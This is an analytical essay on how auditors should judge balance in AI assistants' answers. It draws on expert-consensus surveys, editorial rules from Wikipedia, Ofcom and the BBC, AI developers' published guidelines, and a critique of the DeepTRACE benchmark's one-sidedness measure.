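Agreement fell from 95.2% before the reminder email to 93.2% at the end, so only about 89% of those who replied after it agreed. If people who never reply resemble those who reply late, a survey with a low response rate will overstate agreement. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest treating 93%, not 100%, as the baseline for a solid consensus on a statement worded this way, and comparing later surveys with it.

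In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2026) asked astrobiologists about two announcements in 2025 of possible life beyond Earth. On the planet K2-18b, a telescope had detected possible traces of a gas that living things produce on Earth. Of 496 respondents, 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life there, 65.3% disagreed and 28% were neutral. The other announcement concerned a rock on Mars with mineral spots that microbes often form on Earth. Of 424 respondents, 15.1% agreed, 44.6% disagreed and 40.3% were neutral.

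An auditor could get at least three references from the Mars survey. The first is the share of respondents who agree, 15.1%. The second is the share without the neutral votes, 25%, which makes sense if neutral respondents were abstaining. The third is the average degree of belief, 40.8%, which makes sense if neutral respondents were undecided. The researchers calculated it by converting each answer to a degree of belief, from 5% for "strongly disagree" through 50% for "neutral" to 95% for "strongly agree". An answer that cites five sources for life on Mars and five against fails by the first reference (a probability of 0.01) but passes by the second (0.08) and the third (0.39).

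### Who counts as an expert?

Myers and colleagues found more agreement among people with more expertise. The natural explanation is that experts know the evidence better, but selection could produce the same pattern. People who reject a field's main claims may never enter it, or may struggle to publish there. A survey limited to practising homeopaths would presumably find strong agreement that homeopathy works. In the extreme case, an auditor who treats rejection of a claim as proof of incompetence will always find 100% agreement among the people they count as competent.

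A wider sample reduces that risk but includes people who have never studied the question. *Science*'s news story *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life* (2026) reports both sides of this argument. John Cook, who led the 2013 climate study, warns that surveying too many kinds of scientist could undermine the results. Vickers generally prefers a wide sample, because a narrow one can be biased and miss minority views that later become mainstream.

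How broad a group of experts to count depends on the question. A few specialists can judge whether a particular gas is present in a planet's atmosphere. The origin of Covid-19 involves virology, epidemiology, laboratory safety and the records of Wuhan's markets and institutes, so no single specialism covers it. An auditor can report the level of agreement in both a narrow group and a broad one, and investigate why if the levels differ greatly.

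Expert consensus can also depend on where the experts work. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A survey of American geologists at the time would have found a consensus that an international survey might not have. Vickers told Coda Story that nearly all the respondents to the best survey on climate change came from Western countries.

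### Miller's conditions

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues that outsiders can take a consensus as a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Experts might instead agree by luck, or because of shared interests or social pressure, and three conditions help to rule out these explanations.

The first is that the consensus appears to rest on evidence from different methods that point the same way. The second, social calibration, is that the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, so they really agree on one claim. The third is social diversity. If a consensus includes people from different countries, employers and political camps, a shared interest or prejudice is less likely to explain it.

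The claim that humans cause climate change strongly meets the first condition, since basic physics, temperature records and satellite measurements all support it. The supporting data for the β amyloid claim came from one laboratory, so it meets the condition poorly. The results from Argentina illustrate the second condition, because scientists who seemed to disagree about Covid-19 may only have applied a different standard for "beyond reasonable doubt".

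*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, 2025) found a significant degree of consensus that life exists elsewhere, although nobody has detected any. In one sample, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists thought it likely that at least basic extraterrestrial life exists. Their inference may be sound, but it can't draw on many kinds of direct evidence, and people who doubt that alien life exists are probably less likely to become astrobiologists.

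An auditor who applies Miller's conditions has to find out where the evidence came from, which is part of the work that deference was supposed to avoid. But it is still easier to find out how many laboratories produced the data than to judge whether each one did its work well.

### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on excess acid, often made worse by stress. In the early 1980s two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, found a spiral bacterium (now called *Helicobacter pylori*) in the stomachs of many ulcer patients and proposed that it was a cause.

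Specialists had reasons to doubt that a bacterium caused ulcers. Most thought that bacteria couldn't live for long in stomach acid, and many people who carry the bacterium never develop an ulcer. Drugs that reduce acid also healed ulcers, which seemed to confirm the standard view. But those drugs could help whether the original cause was acid or infection, so their success was weak evidence for one over the other.

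Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. More persuasively, trials showed that ulcers returned much less often after antibiotics cleared the infection. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Suppose that 97% of specialists in 1985 rejected the bacterial explanation of peptic ulcers. If ten citations were drawn at random in proportion to specialists' views, the probability that two or more would support Warren and Marshall is about 0.03. An audit against consensus would therefore have failed an answer with two such citations and passed one with none. The specialists' agreement was also weaker evidence than their numbers suggested, because few of them had tested for an infection themselves.

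### The origin of Covid-19

The consensus in the ulcer case was real but wrong, whereas in early 2020 the public saw more agreement among scientists about the origin of Covid-19 than there was. That February a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. In March five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they didn't believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Many journalists took such statements to mean that scientists had settled the question.

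Private messages released later showed that some of the *Nature Medicine* authors had taken a laboratory origin more seriously than their paper suggested. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of interests for Peter Daszak, who had helped organise the statement and whose organisation had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2021, another group of scientists wrote in *Science* that natural and laboratory origins both remained viable.

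A signed statement shows how many people agree but not how many were asked or would have refused to sign. Vickers and colleagues make this point about lists of dissenters, which organised campaigns of doubt often use. If 20,000 scientists answer a survey and 93% agree, about 1,400 do not, so a petition with 1,000 dissenting names is compatible with a strong consensus. Likewise, a few dozen signatures supporting the majority view could come from a field that is nearly unanimous or from one in which most people are unsure.

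The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of experts on the origin of COVID-19 in 2024. On average, they thought a natural origin more likely but gave a research accident a substantial probability. Vickers and colleagues note that the survey had only 168 respondents and a response rate of 14.8%, so its exact percentages would be an unreliable reference. The survey still suggests that an answer calling the question open in 2020 would have been more accurate than one treating it as settled, though an auditor relying on the early statements would have marked down the more accurate answer.

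### A changed page at the CDC

People often rely on official statements to learn what experts think. For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism, in line with large studies from several countries. In November 2025 the agency changed the page, calling this claim not evidence-based on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics and many other medical bodies rejected the new statement.

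An auditor who used the CDC's page to represent expert opinion would have had to reverse the reference overnight, although there was no sign that specialists had changed their minds. By the likelihood test, a page that one official can rewrite adds little evidence about what the agency's scientists think. Many Americans seem to make a similar distinction. *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a February survey of 1,650 adults, who had more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders. On specific topics, respondents also trusted major professional associations more than the federal agencies.

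The change is a hard test for AI assistants because signals of authority that are usually helpful now conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer government sources, a preference that is sensible until a government page disagrees with the specialists. An assistant that searches the web may retrieve the new wording, while one answering from memory may repeat the old page as if it were current.

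An auditor can tell these failures apart by asking an assistant whether vaccines cause autism, once with search on and once with it off, and then asking what the CDC says about it. Answers to the first question should report that large studies have found no link and that most specialist bodies accept this. The answer to the second should describe the CDC's revised page and say that those bodies disagree with it. Leaving out the CDC's new position would make that answer wrong, even if the assistant did so to protect the reader. On the first question, an assistant would create false balance if it presented the CDC and the paediatricians as two equal camps.

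### Sound dissent and mistaken dissent

Critics of deference can point to Warren and Marshall as a case where the expert consensus was wrong. They can also argue that deference could create a feedback loop that makes such errors harder to correct. If assistants cite sources in proportion to current opinion, fewer people will read dissenting work and fewer will test it. Experts use assistants too, so a later survey of experts would partly measure views that the earlier consensus had shaped. Experts would agree more, but their agreement would be weaker evidence because their judgements would be less independent.

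Polling also has critics. The philosopher James Ladyman told Coda Story that science isn't "a flat structure where people vote and everyone has equal say". A scientific institution that wants to take a position usually has a small group investigate and write a report. The historian Gregory Radick added that reducing scientific knowledge to a yes or no loses much. Vickers's first attempt supports Radick's point. Asked whether colours exist in the external world, Durham scientists argued about what the question meant.

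Unlike a poll, a report by a small group can include the reasons for its conclusions, but the group's members influence one another. In the *Science* story, the philosopher Miriam Solomon makes a similar observation about Delphi processes, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their views after seeing feedback. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also make the members' judgements less independent. Polling the members before and after the discussion would show how much of their agreement it produced.

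Defenders of deference reply that the ulcer story is famous partly because such reversals are unusual. Most challenges to a strong consensus fail and people soon forget them, but some do great harm first. From the late 1980s, the biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. South Africa's government considered such views around 2000 and delayed antiretroviral treatment. Researchers later estimated that the delay had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

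Nobody has a complete list of dissenting positions, so we can't calculate how often dissenters are right, but even a guess generous to them favours deference as a starting point. Suppose that of 100 claims rejected by nearly all specialists, five turn out to be right. An assistant that always sides with the specialists misleads its readers about those five, while one that presents every case as evenly balanced misleads them about the other 95.

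An assistant can defer to expert consensus and still report dissent. In 1985 it could have said that nearly all specialists blamed acid for ulcers, described the new bacterial findings, and explained what kind of trial would decide the matter. Readers would have learned what most experts believed and had some warning that it might change. An auditor who only compared the share of citations on each side with the share of experts could fail that answer for giving too much space to the bacterial findings.

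### When a consensus has moved

An auditor who uses consensus as the reference should therefore say in advance what would count as a change in the consensus. Without such a rule, the auditor can dismiss every new dissenter as unqualified or update the reference whenever an official page changes, and a developer whose assistant fails the audit can claim that expert opinion has shifted.

A usable rule specifies the group of experts, the exact statement and the size of change that matters. Vickers and colleagues plan to repeat their K2-18b and Mars surveys in 2028 with the same wording. If each round has about 420 respondents, chance could easily move the Mars figure of 15.1% by up to about five points, so a rise to 18% could easily be chance, while a rise to 25% would be hard to explain that way. C-SCOPE, the centre at Durham that runs the surveys, has provisional agreement from more than 80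 institutions to take part in its 2024–27 phase, which should make repeated polls possible in other fields.

Where no survey exists, an auditor can use regular expert assessments instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, judged in 2007 that most of the warming was "very likely" due to human emissions. As Monash Lens recounts, it strengthened this to "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it said it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. The 2021 statement doesn't specify how much of the warming humans caused, so an auditor shouldn't treat the three statements as steps on one scale.

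Expert opinion can also lag behind evidence, as it did with ulcers. The rule should specify what kind of result would prompt a review before the next survey, such as two independent trials showing that antibiotics prevent relapse. Once such results appear, the auditor should stop penalising answers that depart from the old consensus and weigh the new studies directly. Each answer also needs a date so that the auditor can compare it with the evidence and expert opinion available when the assistant wrote it.

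## Rules that make balance depend on the kind of question

Expert opinion can serve as a reference only on questions that experts can answer. Encyclopaedias, broadcasters and AI assistants also handle questions on which experts are still divided, and questions that expertise alone can't answer, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. Institutions with written rules for this usually sort questions by type and ask for balance only on some types, rather than applying one reference to all of them.

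There are usually three classes of question, though their names vary. A settled question is one that the evidence has answered, such as whether humans are warming the planet. An open question is one that evidence could answer but hasn't yet, such as whether there is life on K2-18b. A value question is one that evidence alone can't answer, because people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about what to do.

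### Wikipedia's filtered count

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in those sources. Editors call this due weight. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of the site, suggested a rough test in 2003. An editor can easily find a view in standard reference works if most people in the field hold it, and can easily name prominent supporters if a significant minority does. A view held by only a tiny minority belongs, at most, in an article about that view. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth, who have their own article.

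Due weight depends on how many reliable sources support a view. Requiring reliability stops a thousand copied web pages from outweighing a textbook, but it wouldn't have helped with the β amyloid claim, which spread through medical journals. For medical topics, Wikipedia comes closer to the weight of evidence by preferring reviews and clinical guidelines to single studies, but reviews had repeated that claim too.

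Before weighing claims, Wikipedia editors also separate uncontested facts from opinions and seriously contested claims. They state the facts plainly, without attributing them to anyone, and attribute the rest to the people who hold them. When reliable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, the article should describe both positions, which can lead to an equal split even though the rule never assumes one at the start.

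### "Due" impartiality in British broadcasting

Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, requires news to be reported with due accuracy and due impartiality. It defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, and says impartiality doesn't mean equal time for every view. Extra rules cover political controversies and current public policy. On major matters of this kind, broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. Ofcom sets no percentages, so editors must judge how much weight each view is due, and Ofcom can review their decisions afterwards.

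In 2007 Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that denied that humans were causing climate change. Ofcom ruled in 2008 that scientists had largely settled the cause of warming before the broadcast, so the cause was not a matter of political controversy and the extra impartiality rules didn't apply to the four parts of the film that disputed it. The rules did apply to the fifth part, which attacked climate policies affecting Africa, and Ofcom found that this part broke them. The duty of due accuracy didn't apply to the film because it covers only news. Classifying the question as settled had therefore freed the broadcaster from having to include the scientists' side. A rule that stops requiring balance on settled questions needs to require accuracy instead.

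In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of the BBC's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. Jones praised the coverage overall but thought the BBC applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. He imagined a programme in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, a campaigner insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is somewhere around 4.5.

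Six years later, the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 interviewed Lord Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who campaigned against climate policies. Lawson falsely said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter didn't correct him. Ofcom ruled in April 2018 that the BBC had breached the rule on due accuracy. Broadcasters could still interview people like Lawson, as long as they challenged false statements about the science.

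The BBC's head of news then sent staff a briefing that divided the subject by kind of question, much as an auditor might. Under the briefing, journalists didn't need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial. They could include sceptics in debates about how fast the climate will change, which is an open question, or about what governments should do, which is partly a question of values.

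### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public guide to how its models should behave, also sorts questions by type. On factual questions, OpenAI wants its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the models should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so the models should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI wants a straightforward answer rather than "false neutrality".

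Under the guide, when a topic has several perspectives, models should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide attention according to each one's "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict, and the guide gives no rule for which takes priority. The level of acceptance also depends on whether the public or specialists are counted, for example if 40% of the public but only 1% of specialists believe a claim.

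OpenAI treats some omissions as lies. By default, its models should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Such withholding is close to selective omission as defined here, except that it must be deliberate, and a self-reinforcing search can leave out the same evidence unintentionally.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but list no changes to the rules on objectivity. The August revision clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user's question assumes its own answer.

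Anthropic bases its guidance on whether there is consensus rather than on the type of question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, remain factually accurate on sensitive ones, and try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

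Surveys of experts can measure empirical consensus, as they have for climate change. Moral consensus is harder to measure because there is no obvious group to survey. Nearly everyone condemns slavery, but an auditor who looked for a moral consensus on the death penalty would get different results in different countries.

Both companies let others change these defaults. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for example in an app for practising debates, and OpenAI lets developers and users ask for a particular viewpoint. An auditor needs to know what instructions the assistant had, because a one-sided answer may be what the user wanted.

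The US government has written rules of this kind for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers both settled and open questions, because models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

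The order doesn't define a reference for either principle. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, a label that many of the order's supporters would call a plain description and many of its critics a partisan judgement. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Its guidance relied largely on documents from the vendor and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency could follow the guidance without deciding what split of views an answer should contain.

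### Neutrality on value questions

On a value question, none of the four references gives a correct split. A count of sources shows who publishes most. Evidence can show what a policy would do, but not how much each effect matters. A survey of moral philosophers would be informative, but few people would use it to decide whether euthanasia should be legal. An equal split depends on which sides someone chooses. An answer on abortion that gives half its space to people who would ban it entirely and half to people who would allow it at any stage leaves out everyone in between.

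Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) to judge an answer by how people on each side receive it. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral assistant should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to leave people's voting intentions unchanged would hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their views. Stray also rejects the idea that the assistant should present only facts, because that leaves open which facts to present.

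Stray's alternative is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it or would have preferred a different answer. Among answers that every side approves at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's approach, which aims for text that the main parties to a dispute can all accept as a fair account of their views. A reward model could also learn to predict people's approval.

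Strict equality can lead to odd choices. Suppose 60% of each side approve of answer X, while answer Y gets 75% from one side and 65% from the other. Both sides prefer Y, but the rule picks X because its rates are equal. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which suggests a better rule. If a₁(x) and a₂(x) are the approval rates of the two sides for answer x, the developer would choose the answer that maximises

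min(a₁(x), a₂(x)).

This rule picks Y, whose lower rate is 65%.

People who know how the developer will use their replies could still manipulate the result. Suppose that, if everyone replied honestly, 60% of each side would approve of a balanced answer, while 70% of side 1 and 40% of side 2 would approve of an answer slanted towards side 1. The balanced answer would win by 60 to 40. But if half of the balanced answer's supporters on side 1 falsely claim that it misrepresents them, its approval on that side drops to 30%, and the slanted answer wins by 40 to 30.

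Stray acknowledges other difficulties. Someone has to identify the sides and decide which are significant, and surveying more than three to five groups may be impractical. An adversary could try to make a model overestimate how popular a fringe position is, perhaps by planting text in its training data. In the most bitter disputes, people tend to see even careful and balanced reports as biased against them, so the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side.

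Stray's example of such a dispute is whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. A small model gave three answers, one leaning towards no, one leaning towards yes, and one listing arguments for both. Stray expects the third to get the most equal approval but didn't survey anyone to check.

The method is less suitable for settled questions. Stray suggests that if a user believes the Earth is flat, an assistant should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will be more convincing. But Imundo and Rapp's results suggest that such a pairing can mislead. Stray also argues that people who value accuracy will reject an answer that leaves out important evidence. That would discourage selective omission, but it wouldn't prevent false balance, because both sides might approve of an answer that presents their evidence fully without indicating which evidence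 is stronger.

Maximum equal approval therefore works best once someone has established that a question is about values. Stray partly accepts this, since he thinks a question nobody debates has a reasonable consensus answer and doesn't need the method.

### Should a vaccine be compulsory?

Many disputes combine facts and values, so an auditor can't put the whole question in one class. For example, OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives one paragraph to the benefits and one to the drawbacks, and adds that the choice depends partly on society's values. One drawback it lists is that rich people may move their money abroad. How much money would leave is an empirical question, and the answer gives no evidence on it.

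*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a suggestion that fits such cases. A model would separate the empirical claims from the value judgements and then say what follows for people with particular values, instead of presenting "both sides".

The question of whether a government should make measles vaccination compulsory contains at least three narrower questions.

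| Question | Class | What a fair answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vaccine safe and effective? | Settled | The finding and the evidence for it, with known side effects |
| Would compulsion raise vaccination rates? | Open | The main studies on each side and how strong they are |
| When may a state compel people to protect others? | Value | The best case for each main position, with no verdict |

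On safety and effectiveness, the answer should report that two doses of the vaccine prevent about 97% of measles cases and that large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism. It should also mention the real side effects, such as occasional seizures caused by fever, because leaving them out would be selective omission. It doesn't need an equal number of sources that call the vaccine dangerous.

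The effect of compulsory vaccination is less certain. Italy made the measles vaccine compulsory in 2017, and the share of two-year-olds who had received it rose from about 87% in 2016 to 93% in 2018. But Italy also had a large measles outbreak in 2017, which may have persuaded some parents to vaccinate their children even without the law. Sweden has long had high vaccination rates without compulsion. An answer that cited only Italy or only Sweden would leave readers too confident about whether compulsion matters.

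Even if researchers settled both factual questions, people could still disagree about how to weigh a parent's freedom to refuse against the safety of babies who are too young for the vaccine. An answer should explain the cases for and against compulsory vaccination, as well as intermediate positions such as allowing exemptions or requiring vaccination only for school.

The factual and ethical parts of a question remain connected even when they are discussed separately, because a reader's values affect which evidence could change their conclusion. Suppose a law would compel 100,000 unwilling people to be vaccinated and prevent an estimated 20 deaths, or one for every 5,000 people. Researchers put the true number between 5 and 50, so preventing one death could mean compelling anywhere from 2,000 to 20,000 people. A reader who would accept compelling at most 1,000 people to prevent one death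 should oppose the law anywhere in that range, and one who would accept 50,000 should support it. But if a reader's limit is 10,000, a new study could reverse the decision. An assistant usually doesn't know its reader's limit, so it should include the evidence on how well compulsion works even when the user asks only about the ethics.

An auditor should also label each source's stance on the narrower question it addresses, because a study showing that the vaccine is safe is not an argument for requiring people to take it.

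### Who sorts the questions?

The most serious objection to all these rules is that they turn the dispute into one about how questions are classified. Once someone classifies a question as settled, one side loses most of its claim to space before anyone looks at the citations. People who reject a scientific finding therefore have a reason to call it open, and people who favour a policy have a reason to present it as part of the science. Inkstain's objection to Boykoff and Boykoff concerned the second problem.

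With AI assistants, a few employees of a company may sort questions for hundreds of millions of users. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the constitution or who must approve changes. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes the decision to publish the constitution but finds it unclear what sources the company's more specific guidelines draw on, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, the journalist Sibarium (2026) profiled the ethicists who shape Claude's values. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" and aim for judgements that a wide range of people can be comfortable with.

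An auditor who applies one standard of balance to every question is still sorting the questions by default. Expecting an equal split everywhere treats every settled question as open, and deferring to experts everywhere treats value questions as matters of expertise.

An auditor can limit the influence of whoever classifies the questions and make that influence visible. Two groups with different politics could classify the questions separately and publish their reasons before anyone collects the assistant's answers. Suppose they agree on 90 questions out of 100, and the assistant passes on 80 of those. Even if classification alone decides the result on each of the other ten, the overall pass rate must be between 80% and 90%. The auditor can publish that range with the ten disputed questions, so that readers can classify them for themselves and work out their own result.

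## How an audit that rewards balance marks down accurate answers

DeepTRACE counts an answer as one-sided unless it contains both pro and con statements, and it treats all of its debate questions as open. DeepTRACE publishes its method, questions and results, so we can work out how this rule scores an assistant that gets the facts right.

### Where the rule came from

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues released DeepTRACE in September 2025. They took its 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that collects arguments on both sides of disputed topics, and worded them to lean one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labels each statement in an answer as pro if it agrees with the question's slant and con if it disagrees.

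The researchers then rate each system by its share of one-sided answers. Below 20% is "acceptable", 20% to 40% is "borderline", and 40% or more is "problematic". All the deep research systems in the original paper were problematic, with scores from 54.7% to 94.8%. In a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call these bands illustrative and say they base their comparisons on the percentages themselves.

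The rule grew out of complaints from users. In an earlier study, *Search Engines in an AI Era*, much the same team (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) watched 21 people who had a doctorate or were working towards one use AI search engines and Google. Participants first rated their agreement with statements such as "Zoos should exist", and then searched for answers to questions that leaned towards or against their own view, such as "Why should zoos not exist?" Nineteen of the 21 complained that the answers left out other viewpoints. One said an answer had conformed to the question even though its sources discussed both positives and negatives.

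The researchers turned the complaints into 16 design recommendations and built measures for some of them. They used "Provide balanced answers" as the test for one-sidedness. Another recommendation was to put expert sources first when they can answer a question definitively, but the measure paired with it calculates how many of the sources that support a statement the answer cites, and it treats a blog post the same as a systematic review. The audit therefore measures the balance that users asked for but not the authority of sources, which would protect a correct answer to a settled question.

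No other part of DeepTRACE checks whether an answer is correct either. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they focused on answer format, sources and citations because those were the main themes in the user study.

### Can an accurate answer fail?

The case against the rule is that it can fail an accurate answer. This follows if an answer passes only when it contains a statement on each side, and if the evidence on some questions supports only one side, so that an accurate answer doesn't need a statement for the other.

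The first premise is true by definition, but whether an answer fails depends on how the language model labels the answer's statements. Suppose someone asks, "Why do vaccines cause autism?" An accurate answer explains that they don't, describes the large studies that found no link, and mentions that a journal retracted a 1998 paper that claimed to have found one. Most of these statements clearly disagree with the question, but the one about the 1998 paper could go in any of the three groups. If the model labels it as agreeing with the question, the answer passes by luck.

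Nobody knows how often such luck occurs. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of human annotators on two tasks, rating how confident an answer sounds (a correlation of 0.72) and deciding whether a source supports a statement (0.62). They report no such comparison for the pro and con labels.

A short answer can be accurate and sufficient without mentioning the other side. For example, a person who asks whether the Earth is flat doesn't need to hear from people who think it is. Mentioning the other side, if only to explain what is wrong with it, is often good practice, but a possible objection to the second premise goes too far in claiming that a complete answer always does this.

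Many accurate answers will pass the audit without false balance because they already include qualifications. For example, ProCon asks whether vaping is safer than smoking cigarettes. The UK's National Health Service advises that vaping is substantially less harmful, but not harmless. A good answer would say both and add that the long-term effects are uncertain. The model could easily count these qualifications as statements on the other side. Accurate answers are most likely to fail on yes/no questions where nothing true can be said for one side, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

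### How many of the questions are settled?

Accurate answers can fail the audit, but how many did depends on how many of DeepTRACE's questions have settled answers, and probably few do. Of the first nine topics in ProCon's alphabetical list, six are about what someone should do, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether students should dissect animals. The other three are whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels, whether artificial intelligence is good for society and whether binge-watching is good for you.

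None of these three questions is settled. The energy question, which DeepTRACE uses, is the most factual, but the answer depends on how soon the replacement must happen, what it may cost and what "effectively" means. The supporters quoted in ProCon's *Can Alternative Energy Effectively Replace Fossil Fuels?* include an energy and telecoms company and the president of Friends of the Earth, both with a stake in the answer. An assistant that gave only their side would omit a real dispute.

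Narayanan Venkit and colleagues don't sort their questions into settled and open ones, but a calculation shows how many would have to be settled to change a system's rating. Suppose a system gives k one-sided answers to N questions, and s of the questions are settled. To be as generous as possible to the system, assume that it was one-sided on all the settled questions and right every time. Without those questions, its rate would be

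(k − s) / (N − s).

GPT-5's deep research mode had the lowest rate of one-sided answers among the deep research systems, about 92 out of 168. If 17 questions (10%) were settled, its rate on the rest would be 75/151, or 50%, which is still problematic. For the rate to fall below 40%, at least 42 questions, a quarter of the total, would have to be settled. Copilot's Think Deeper mode, with about 159 one-sided answers, would need 154 settled questions.

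With so many policy questions in the set, even 42 is hard to believe. So the objection doesn't overturn DeepTRACE's main finding, that these systems often gave one side of a question that had two. The objection matters more when others reuse the rule. The researchers designed the audit so that people could replace the questions and apply it in other settings. A set of questions about vaccines or climate science would have a much higher share of settled ones.

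### Bottled water

The best evidence in the rule's defence is a pair of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode, which argued for a ban on bottled water when the researchers asked why we should ban it and against a ban when they asked why we should not. The second answer claimed that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that one university's ban had increased plastic waste by 8.5% because students bought other drinks. It also mentioned that some American communities lack safe tap water.

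Those may all be good points, but someone who had asked the opposite question needed to hear them too, because the right policy on bottled water doesn't depend on which way the user phrased the question.

Users may also be less likely to notice the problem when an answer agrees with them. Venkit and colleagues found that participants checked fewer citations when the question leaned towards their own view, which is when the answer was most likely to agree with them. Participants then hovered over an average of 1.1 citations and clicked 0.5, compared with 3.0 and 1.7 when the question leaned the other way.

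Giving both sides seems a sensible default for policy questions, even though a leading question could sometimes be a request for one side. A student who has to argue against a ban in a school debate may type exactly what the researchers typed, and would be annoyed if half the answer argued for the ban. An auditor can't tell this student from an undecided voter by the wording alone. But the student can easily ask for one side explicitly, while the voter may not realise that the answer has left anything out.

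The answer against a ban also shows how little the rule requires. It includes the reason for banning bottled water, which is to reduce plastic waste and resource use, and a later concession that the environmental impact is real. If the language model counted either as support for a ban, the answer would pass, even though almost everything else in it is against one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues fairly describe the answer as "predominantly one-sided", but their rule detects only answers that are completely one-sided. DeepTRACE's percentages may therefore understate the problem on policy questions.

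### Sixty settled questions and forty open ones

A different mix of questions can reverse the ranking of good and bad assistants. Suppose an auditor applies DeepTRACE's rule to 100 leading questions, of which 60 are settled and 40 are open. Half of the settled questions lean towards the truth and half lean away from it. Three assistants answer them:

- The accurate assistant gives only the established finding on settled questions and both sides on open ones.
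- The balanced assistant presents two evenly matched sides on every question.
- The agreeable assistant argues for whichever side the question leans towards.

| Assistant | One-sided answers | Rating | Answers that fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | Problematic | 100 |
| Balanced | 0% | Acceptable | 40 |
| Agreeable | 100% | Problematic | 30 |

The accurate assistant gets the same rating as the agreeable one, and the balanced assistant gets a better rating than either, even though it misleads readers on all 60 settled questions. The researchers recommend ignoring the bands and comparing the percentages, which separates the accurate assistant from the agreeable one but still puts the balanced one first.

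The accurate assistant's score is the percentage of questions that are settled. If only 10 of the 100 were settled, it would score 10% and be acceptable. The ProCon questions are probably closer to this case, which is why the rule does less damage there. But if even one question in the set is settled, the balanced assistant scores better than the accurate one.

An accurate assistant and a mostly inaccurate one can also get the same score. A fourth assistant might give only one side on all 40 open questions, give false balance on 40 of the settled ones, and correctly state the finding on the remaining 20. It is one-sided on 60% of questions, just like the accurate assistant, but only 20 of its answers fit the evidence.

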